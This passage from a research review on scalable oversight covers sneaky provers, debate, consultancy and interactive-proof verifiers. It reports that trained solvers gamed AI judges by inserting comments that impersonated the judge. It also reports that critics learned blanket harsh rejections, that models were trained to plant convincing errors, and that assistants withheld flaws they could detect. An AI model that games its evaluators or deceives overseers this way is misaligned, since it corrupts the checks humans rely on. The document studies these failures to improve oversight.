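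Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on subjects with known answers will also work on subjects without them. That is plausible if the training covers many subjects, but they used only one dataset and did not test whether the verifier transfers to other subjects. They also suggest using weaker signals, such as whether several independent solutions agree. The automatic step labels of Chen and colleagues also depend on a known final answer, so they do not solve the problem for subjects that lack one.

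Formal proof is a more robust option. A checker such as Lean can confirm a proof without knowing the answer in advance. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. *Checking the Checkers* cites a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers that system accepted were correct.

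### Failed attacks are weak evidence of soundness

Kirchner and colleagues rank their verifiers but do not claim that they are sound. They reason that if every attack takes longer against a newer verifier, an attacker needs more compute to fool it. This is a fair way to measure progress, but it only holds for attackers who use methods similar to those tested.

*Checking the Checkers* reports two examples of the problem. One verifier of reasoning steps withstood attacks that used its gradients to search for weaknesses, but a model trained against it by reinforcement learning found a way to exploit it. In another experiment, training against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random starting point, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A tester who ran that attack only once would have had an even chance of missing the weakness.

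Another reply is to narrow the definition of soundness. Kirchner and colleagues limit theirs to the helpful prover's own model family, arguing that those are the models whose answers people will actually use. This is more realistic than the classical requirement, but soundness has to be tested again whenever a stronger model arrives. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. In *Checking the Checkers*, the share of wrong answers that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models it judged became stronger.

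### A model trained to mislead

By design, adversarial training produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors. Chen and colleagues found that 21.5% of their generator's altered steps initially ruined the solution, and 20.6% of those fooled the original critic. After two rounds of training, the figures were 33.6% and 30.3%, so the share of attempts that did both rose from about 4% to about 10%.

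OpenAI lists the sneaky prover, the helpful prover and the verifier as useful products of the method. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to plant errors for training critics, and Chen and colleagues later did essentially that. This use is a good reason to build a sneaky prover, but it doesn't justify releasing one.

Keeping the sneaky prover private is harder when the two roles share one set of weights. Kirchner and colleagues switched their prover to the sneaky role by adding a passage to its prompt that presented the subtle flaw as a study aid. Anyone who could write the helpful prover's prompt might be able to do the same. Training the sneaky prover as a separate model would avoid this and might reduce the helpful prover's loss of accuracy. But it would cost more, and the two models might be more likely to develop different styles.

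These models learned to plant errors in maths solutions. That skill may be narrow, but none of the experiments tested whether the models also became more deceptive in other tasks.

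## Debate, single advisers and the judge

Training against sneaky provers gives a verifier practice with misleading arguments, but it must still judge new ones without help. Debate protects the verifier by having a second capable model argue against the first while the verifier decides. Both protections involve a model that argues for something false, so they are easy to confuse. After training, a verifier keeps what it learned from misleading arguments even when it has only one adviser, whereas a debate opponent helps only if it is present and notices the error.

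The erasure task shows why neither can replace the other. If a verifier relies on the private code in which token 5 means "1" and token 8 means "0", one side of a debate can send token 5 and the other token 8, whatever the input. The code then gives the verifier no information, so a liar can't exploit it, but the verifier has to guess. When *x* is 1, the honest debater could send token 1 as proof, but that helps only a verifier that has learned why token 1 is better than token 5.

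*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer unaided. Two models play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for comparison. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

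| Arrangement | Who argues | For which answer | Who challenges a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative training | one prover | the correct one | nobody, because the prover makes none |
| Adversarial training | one prover, or a helpful and a sneaky one | sometimes a wrong one | the verifier, using what it has learned |
| Consultancy | one adviser | an assigned one, wrong half the time | the judge alone |
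| Debate | two debaters | opposing ones | the other debater |

In consultancy and debate, whether the judge also learns is a separate choice, and the experiments differ on it.

### Why an opponent can expose a false claim

Suppose a debater misstates the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The opponent asks the debater for the sums of the first and second halves. If these don't add up to the claimed total, the judge sees the error at once. If they do, at least one is false, and the opponent picks a half with a false sum to split again. After ten rounds of halving, the two sides disagree about a single number, which the judge looks up.

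The main theoretical result of Irving and colleagues rests on the same idea. With optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who assesses an answer directly can settle only questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

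"Optimal play" is a demanding condition because the opponent has to know which half is wrong and the judge has to follow the dispute down to the last number. In practice, the proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An early experiment with handwritten digits gave some support. When two agents chose the six pixels a classifier could see, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

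### Experiments with hidden texts

Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters and consultants could read the story and show the judge short verified quotations. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. Nobody trained the judges in advance, but they learned the correct answer after every session, so they could improve with practice.

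Judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when a single person advised them. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the single-adviser cases that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did not help. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, largely because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving them. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

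Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection, with language models as the experts. To make the experts more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, and language-model judges reached 76% and 54%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The model judges had no training for the task. The human judges practised first, and the researchers then selected 21 of the 30 based on how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers.

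Accuracy understates how badly a judge can do with a lone adviser. If the adviser argues for the right answer exactly half the time, then

$$\text{false-acceptance rate} = \tfrac12 + \text{agreement} - \text{accuracy}$$

where agreement is the share of sessions in which the judge sides with the adviser. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge of Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Together with an accuracy of 54%, that implies a false-acceptance rate of at least 86%. This is not far from the 100% of the cooperatively trained verifiers of 2021, although this judge had never trained with a helpful prover. Its general tendency to agree was enough.

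Debate has an advantage when the judge cannot see the text, because a second expert can reveal passages that the first left out. A broader comparison in 2024 also included mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see everything it needed. It again used judges with no special training. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, debate beat consultancy but offered only a limited benefit over a judge working alone.

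The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. A consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than a model that tries to be right and usually is. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case. It is a fair test of whether a judge can resist deception, but it provides little evidence of how often people with an ordinary assistant end up with a wrong answer.

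### Training the judge, the debaters or both

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) combined the two protections. Debaters based on Claude 2 wrote arguments for both answers to a question about a hidden text, and reinforcement learning rewarded whichever argument the judge preferred. At the same time, the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions, each shown with both arguments. Neither debater saw the other's argument, so there were no rebuttals.

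On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from learning to guess answers from the questions. Each version of the judge was evaluated on the same pool of debaters, so the results are good evidence that the judge itself improved. They don't show whether it would resist a new debater or a lone dishonest adviser. Radhakrishnan proposed a similar test for future work, in which the judge is frozen while the debaters continue training on a new task.

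Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, using human judgements of debates and consultancies from the two earlier studies. They then froze the judge and trained two versions of a much smaller Llama 3 model to persuade it, one as a debater and one as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultants more persuasive but made no detectable difference to accuracy.

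Their figures allow a rough estimate of how each step changed the judge's resistance to a lone adviser. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so it must have accepted at least 44% of false claims even if it accepted every true one. After fine-tuning, it agreed with the initial consultant only 36% of the time. Accuracy in consultancy averaged 68%, which by the formula above gives a false-acceptance rate of about 18%. Once the consultant had trained against the judge, agreement rose to 50%, which puts the rate at about 32%. Practice with misleading arguments therefore seems to have helped the judge a good deal, but further training of the consultant against the frozen judge then reversed part of the improvement. The judge's caution also led it to reject nearly half of the true claims from the initial consultant.

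Training almost doubled how much debaters quoted from the story and reduced how much consultants quoted by 70%, though the consultants' figure varied a lot. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuades one particular judge.

The opponent's main contribution was not refutation. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

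- The judge reads one consultant's case and decides (68% accurate).
- The judge assesses a case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results (72%).
- The judge reads both cases together, though neither consultant has seen the other's (75%).
- Two debaters respond to each other (77%).

Most of the gain came from the judge reading a case for each answer. Judges were as accurate after one round of debate, which allowed no rebuttals, as after two. This fits Radhakrishnan's result, which also involved no rebuttals. It is less encouraging for the theory, in which the judge succeeds because the opponent finds the false step.

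The table shows how the judges in these experiments had learned, with accuracy in per cent.

| Study | Judge | How the judge learned | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | people | correct answer after each session | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | people | correct answer after each session | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | people | practice phase | 88 | 78 |
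| Khan and colleagues | language models | no training for the task | 76 | 54 |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | correct answers, alongside the debaters | 77.7 | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | human judgements of earlier sessions | 77 | 68 |

### Debate as a source of rewards

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and the most informative results on training with it come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a frozen, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes that rejected the solution. They used the known answers only to measure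 the results.

The baseline soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held steady after its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% against 72.6%, while a model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

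The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also make it harder for a critic to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules constrain them.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a Qwen3 model as solver and critic and a fixed Llama 3.1 8B judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the version with two critiques, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still kept rising and ended above the consultancy baseline,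 though these results come from a single random seed.

Unlike the prover that always argues for "yes", this critic always argues for "no", so it threatens completeness rather than soundness. Because the judge is frozen, it can't learn that harsh words don't predict errors. Training both debaters against it therefore tests a frozen verifier from both sides.

Another result from Kenton and colleagues also suggests that a capable, truthful adviser is of limited use to a judge that can't recognise good evidence. They trained a critic with access to the known answers. It learned reasonably well when its task was to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth.

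It is unclear whether the opponent also has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that optimising both sides gave no measurable improvement over optimising only the solver against a frozen critic. Their method only selects the best of several samples, and Wells and colleagues note that such methods miss strategies the original model would almost never produce. Reinforcement learning can reach those strategies, which may be why a frozen critic was not enough for Kenton and colleagues.

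Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge without special training. The critic could agree or disagree with a solution, and the consultant in the baseline defended its own answer rather than an assigned one. This removes the unfairness of the earlier comparisons. In three of the five model pairings, debate reduced the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in wrong rejections. It made no difference in the other two.

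In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after seeing a critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence. So an adversarial format does not by itself stop a judge from trusting a critic instead of checking the solution. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but before relying on a critic it is easy to test whether it tells right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge keeps checking solutions after seeing its opinion.

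### Judges with beliefs of their own

On most real questions, judges have some reason to prefer one answer, unlike judges asked about a story they have not read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges received no training.

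Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% is still close to a coin flip. Panels that weighted their members' votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started with much higher accuracy than the people, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall.

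A cooperative format may suit weak judges better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, the paper reports an average gain of 6.3% for the weakest judge and losses of 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The suggested reason is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. This would be dangerous if the advisers agreed on something false, since neither adviser would have a reason to point out the flaw.

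### Obfuscated arguments

In the example with 1,024 numbers, the opponent could always tell which half was wrong. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by splitting a problem into many parts and answering them so that exactly one answer is wrong, but no feasible amount of computation will reveal which. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error, and so can lose the debate despite being right. With 100 parts, a guess would find the error 1% of the time.

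In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover still splits the problem and answers the parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each answer a probability of being correct. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

Suppose one of 100 answers is wrong and neither side can find it. The estimator can give each answer a 99% probability of being correct. These probabilities imply that about one answer is wrong, so they don't support the prover's conclusion. To win, the prover would have to single out the wrong answer, for which 99% is a serious error, but it can't tell which one that is. For a correct answer, the estimate is off by only 1 percentage point. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most 1/*q*² for *q* parts, which is 0.01 percentage points here. The prover can therefore no longer benefit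 from a flaw that it can't find itself.

The proof assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It also assumes ideal players, and trained models may not behave like them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

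### Doing without an opponent

Prover-estimator debate still needs an opponent roughly as capable as the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection: debate gives the verifier a powerful ally, but oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model.

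If the rules of a debate assign opposing answers to a two-choice question, one debater always argues for the right answer, and the reward for winning gives even a dishonest model a reason to argue well. But the rules can't ensure that the model is capable enough or that it tries. In the human debates of 2023, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the cases that the judge got wrong. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots.

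Both papers replace the opponent with an interactive proof, in which the verifier's own checks catch a lying prover. This is difficult for the many tasks that depend on an *oracle*, a source of answers, such as a human expert or a database, whose inner workings the proof can't use. Suppose a model has drafted a contract, and an expert would have to judge 1,000 passages to approve it. The prover reports what the expert would say about each passage. If the verdict depends on every answer, earlier work shows that the verifier must check them all.

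Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this result by assuming that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To change the output, a prover then has to falsify more than that fraction, and random checks will probably find a false answer. At ε = 1%, 300 checks have less than a 5% chance of missing every false answer, whether the task involves thousands of answers or billions. The prover also has to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. It sends checksums of its answers at the start, which keeps it from changing them once the verifier reveals what it will check.

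A second protocol works for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, so a false version is wrong at nearly every point and the verifier needs only one query. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

Robustness is a strong assumption. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that people can often achieve it through redundancy, such as taking the majority view of several experts. This protects against careless experts, but not when a single passage decides the outcome. If ten experts judge each of the 1,000 passages, a prover can hide one harmful clause by falsifying only about six of the 10,000 answers, or 0.06%. The verifier would need well over 1,000 random checks to have a good chance of finding one of them, and with that many checks it could have had an expert read the whole contract. The method fits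 tasks where the outcome depends on many small judgements, such as estimating the overall quality of a large collection of documents.

Guan and colleagues keep the robustness assumption and make the checking more efficient. The verifier controls the computer that runs the prover, so it can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The prover has no memory of its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit.

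In the basic protocol, a false output passes with probability at most one third, however much computing power the prover has, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. Guan and colleagues tested a version with an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Their oracle was a classifier that identifies handwritten digits from six pixels, as in the 2018 experiment. The verifier needed about 76 oracle queries, even for computations that would otherwise require 67 million. Verification was faster than running the computation directly only for computations with more than about seven million queries, and for the largest it took an eighth of the time. These times exclude a one-off preparation step, so the protocol saves time overall only if the verifier checks the same computation on many inputs.

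These verifiers follow fixed rules, like a verifier that checks by dividing, so they cannot learn a private code from a helpful prover. However, someone has to write the task as an explicit series of steps and oracle queries, which is far from how a language model usually argues for an answer. Rewinding also works only if it erases everything the prover could remember. If the prover can save notes to a file or send them to another system, it can find out what the verifier asked before, and the guarantee no longer holds.

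## Oversight that relies on cooperative AI assistants

Interactive proofs assume that the prover may lie. Many proposals for supervising AI, and code-review tools already in daily use, instead give the overseer (the person or model judging another AI's work) an assistant whose job is to help. The overseer acts as the verifier and the assistant as the prover. Usually nobody argues against the assistant, and the overseer's only protection is what it can check on its own.

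### What the assistant sends and what the overseer can check

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. To compare two plans for a transit system, for example, the expert might ask separately about building costs, likely delays and which passengers each plan would serve badly. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

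The assistant sends short answers. The expert can judge unaided whether the subquestions cover the issue and whether the answers contradict each other, but checking every answer would defeat the purpose of the scheme. In the experiments, a fixed program replaced the expert on five algorithmic puzzles. To find the distance between two points in a network, it asked the assistant for the first step of the shortest route and tested whether that point was next to the start. If it wasn't, the program returned "?". Otherwise it asked for the remaining distance and added one. The program would accept a neighbouring point in the wrong direction, and it did not check the remaining distance. Christiano and colleagues see an advantage over human organisations in that the copies have no conflicting interests to manage, because each one trains only to solve the problem it receives.

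To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate the expert's decisions, using 6,000 to 24,000 examples per puzzle. This imitator could learn to trust the assistant out of habit. Early in training, the assistant answers at random, so the bad answers the imitator sees are nonsense rather than plausible errors. Later, the answers are mostly right, so the imitator has little chance to learn how an expert would catch a subtle mistake.

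*Recursive reward modelling* applies a similar idea to evaluation. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a reward model learns to predict a user's feedback and then supplies the rewards for training an agent. When the user can't judge a task alone, agents trained on simpler tasks help evaluate it. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, these assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user can check the grammar on a page unaided, or compare a few chapters with the summary, but has to read the whole book to find everything the summary omitted.

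Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more details to the assistants as they come to trust them. They warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the task, the next agent may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether errors build up from one generation to the next. If each generation preserved 98% of correct judgements and nothing repaired the rest, about 82% would survive ten generations. They suggest remedies, including using several agents at once and training agents to look for mistakes, which would restore some of the opposition that a purely helpful assistant lacks.

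Critique models give the overseer a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human critiques of summaries, then showed people eight of its critiques for each summary. The people also had the original text, so they could check the critiques against it. They found deliberate, well-hidden flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

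Its author also judged whether the critiques that people submitted were valid. About the same share were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), which suggests that people did not become much less careful. But they submitted more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 by my calculation from the published averages.

An assistant may also fail to report flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs of this even in their large models, so a short list of critiques is weak evidence that a summary is good.

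*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of computer code that human raters would rate highly. Contractors planted bugs in programs, then rated critiques of those programs, so they could be sure of at least one bug in each. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, possibly because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

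An overseer can check a critic's comment by running the code or reading the manual, but this takes time, and CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, but more than people without help. CriticGPT also objected to answers that a first person had rated "flawless". In 24% of those cases, a second person who read the objection lowered the rating substantially, compared with 6% of "flawless" answers when the second person saw no critique. Some of the difference must come from real errors, but without known correct answers, the comparison doesn't show how much came from objections that were convincing but wrong.

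OpenAI later put such a critic into everyday use as a code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. Each comment is therefore more trustworthy, but the absence of comments is weaker evidence that the code is correct, and busy developers are likely to read it as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk".

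In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge critiques of critiques. On difficult English questions, people scored 34% alone, 59% with a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, 67% with its critiques of those answers and 64% with its critiques of those critiques. At the last step, their confidence rose slightly while their accuracy fell, though only by two questions out of 64. They also scored slightly below the critiques they were reading (65%), so they were no longer adding anything. The model's answers and critiques were all meant to be correct, and misleading ones would be a harder test.

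### From trained verifiers to assisted overseers

The argument that the verifier experiments should worry users of these schemes has four premises:

1. A verifier that trains only with helpful provers can score perfectly without learning to check.
2. An overseer with a helpful assistant learns under similar conditions, because the advice is usually right and checking it rarely changes the verdict.
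3. People and large models respond to these conditions as small networks did, by relying on the advice instead of the evidence.
4. Some later assistant will argue for false claims.

If all four hold, the overseer will accept many of those claims, and its good record will have given no warning.

Premise 1 is the best supported, by Anil and colleagues' work on small networks and Turan and colleagues' work on a much larger image task. It is still unclear how common the failure would be in richer tasks.

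Premise 2 fits some schemes better than others. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, so they regularly practiced rejecting bad advice. A reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms gives its users much less of this practice. The premise also becomes more accurate as assistants improve. But the verifiers in the experiments received the right answer after every example, and most overseers never learn it. Without that feedback, an overseer has fewer chances to learn a private code or to discover that it was wrong to trust the assistant.

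The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct evidence. A small network starts training without any information that a full stop is irrelevant to the quality of a beer. People already know this, can ask why an assistant might be wrong, and don't learn by gradient descent on thousands of examples. They are therefore unlikely to learn arbitrary codes like token 5. A more plausible parallel is that they would stop doing checks they know how to do.

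Large models fall somewhere in between. The agents of Luo and colleagues learned to stop checking each other's work, but the GPT-4-Turbo judge of Khan and colleagues, which had no such experience, usually sided with a lone adviser. Cooperative practice therefore isn't the only cause of excessive trust.

### How people respond to wrong advice

The most detailed evidence on people comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), in which people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. A fact-checking model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the model was unsure and only about 60% accurate.

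People who saw nothing from the model were right on 71.3% of the sentences it judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Seeing the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised people's accuracy to 86% where the model was right but significantly lowered it where the model was wrong. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy to 79.3% where the model was right, without lowering it where the model was wrong (64.0%, a change that could be due to chance).

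Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", much like a single round of debate. This avoided over-reliance but gave no benefit, even when the model was right. Search results without selected quotations also had no detectable effect.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score now made people less accurate than they were alone. Following a model that is right 60% of the time lowers people's accuracy more once they are better at the task, so this result doesn't show that they had come to trust the model more.

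*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern with more than 420 participants and a wider range of tasks. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing people its two likeliest answers with explanations raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The figures show that people gained little ability to catch the model's errors, but not that the help made them worse at it.

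They also tested a scheme close to iterated amplification, in which the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was least sure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on three tests of detecting deception. The model split up the surface content of a conversation, such as its gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so an overseer could have answered every part correctly and still missed the deception.

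Help from one assistant can also make several overseers agree for the wrong reason. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the ratings, but with only four people the narrower spread could also be chance. If anchoring is common, a majority vote among people with the same assistant provides much less protection than the same number of independent votes.

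In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) said that people were starting to rely on it as proof that code was safe to deploy. Trębacz also described rejecting one of its comments, then finding after an hour's work that the comment was right. Both experiences discourage checking, since the reviewer's advice is usually good and takes a long time to verify.

Together, these studies provide good evidence that people follow wrong AI advice under some conditions. They provide little evidence that working with honest assistants causes this, because none compared people who had practised only with honest help to people who had also received misleading help.

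### How many false claims get through

Premise 4 concerns how often assistants argue for something false. Suppose half of all claims are false, and the overseer accepts every claim that an assistant argues for. Honest assistants argue "yes" only for true claims, but a share *d* of assistants always argues "yes". All true claims then get through, along with a share *d* of the false ones. False claims make up

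$$\frac{\tfrac12 d}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 d} = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

of those accepted. If the overseer instead accepts only 5% of the false claims that assistants argue for, and still accepts every true one, the share is 0.05*d* / (1 + 0.05*d*).

| Share of assistants that always argue "yes" | False share of accepted claims: overseer accepts everything | False share of accepted claims: overseer accepts 5% of false claims |
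|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% |

The top row supports the reasonable objection that assistants may already be honest enough, since an overseer who never checks is wrong about only 1% of all claims there. The table also leaves out the true claims that an overseer may wrongly reject when checking. If the careful overseer rejects 10% of true claims, it is wrong about 5% of all claims, mostly because of these rejections. At *d* = 0.02, checking is worth it only if accepting a false claim is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That may well be the case for a security flaw, but not for a film recommendation.

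The objection is weaker if assistants fail together. A value of 0.02 could mean that one assistant in fifty is dishonest, and the errors are spread thinly. It could also mean that everyone uses the same model and there is a one-in-fifty chance that an update has made it dishonest. The average is the same, but if the shared model has become dishonest, half of the accepted claims are false.

### Assistants that train on the overseer's approval

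More seriously, *d* can depend on the overseer. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point whenever the overseer accepts its claim and 0.2 points for admitting that a claim is false. If the overseer accepts everything, arguing for a false claim earns 1 point, so training pushes *d* towards 1. If the overseer accepts only 5% of false claims, arguing for one earns 0.05 points on average, which is less than the assistant would get for admitting that the claim is false. Both overseers would look equally good with an assistant that was honest to begin with.

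Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build on earlier work to give a general condition for when training on an evaluator's ratings selects a policy that is worse than the best one. The evaluator must overrate the worse policy by at least enough to make up the difference. For example, training can select advice worth 5 points over advice worth 7 if the evaluator rates the first 8 and the second 7. Nobody has to intend deception, because training selects whatever earns the higher rating.

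Human approval also shaped CriticGPT, although the contractors' ratings were tied to planted bugs they knew about. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the training data but introduce new, consistent ones. A consistent bias is worse than random error because a model can learn to exploit it, as models did in the experiments that rewarded only persuasion.

### Overseers that reject good help

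The opposite objection is that practice with misleading assistants may make overseers distrust honest ones too. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained became harder to fool but rejected nearly half of the true claims. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models on compliance tasks. Detailed records of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, and adding a single label removed only part of this effect. The records did not make the models miss errors. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible in these tasks, so the results may not apply when the overseer has to search for it.

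This objection applies to any training that only makes the overseer stricter. Suppose an overseer goes from accepting 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones to accepting 60% and 15%. Under the standard signal-detection model, in which the overseer accepts whatever seems convincing enough, it accepts fewer false claims only because it has raised its threshold, and its ability to tell true from false has not changed. Adversarial practice is valuable if it teaches the overseer what to check. The overseer should then accept fewer false claims while rejecting true claims at the same rate as before.

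### Designs that keep checks independent

The simplest design, based on the results of Jain and colleagues, is to show the overseer the evidence but not the verdict. They also accepted the model's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other sentences to people who saw the quotations. This combination reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the model alone, but it depends on the model's confidence predicting its errors. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a similar arrangement gained only 0.4 points, and the model's confidence did not predict its errors on deception detection.

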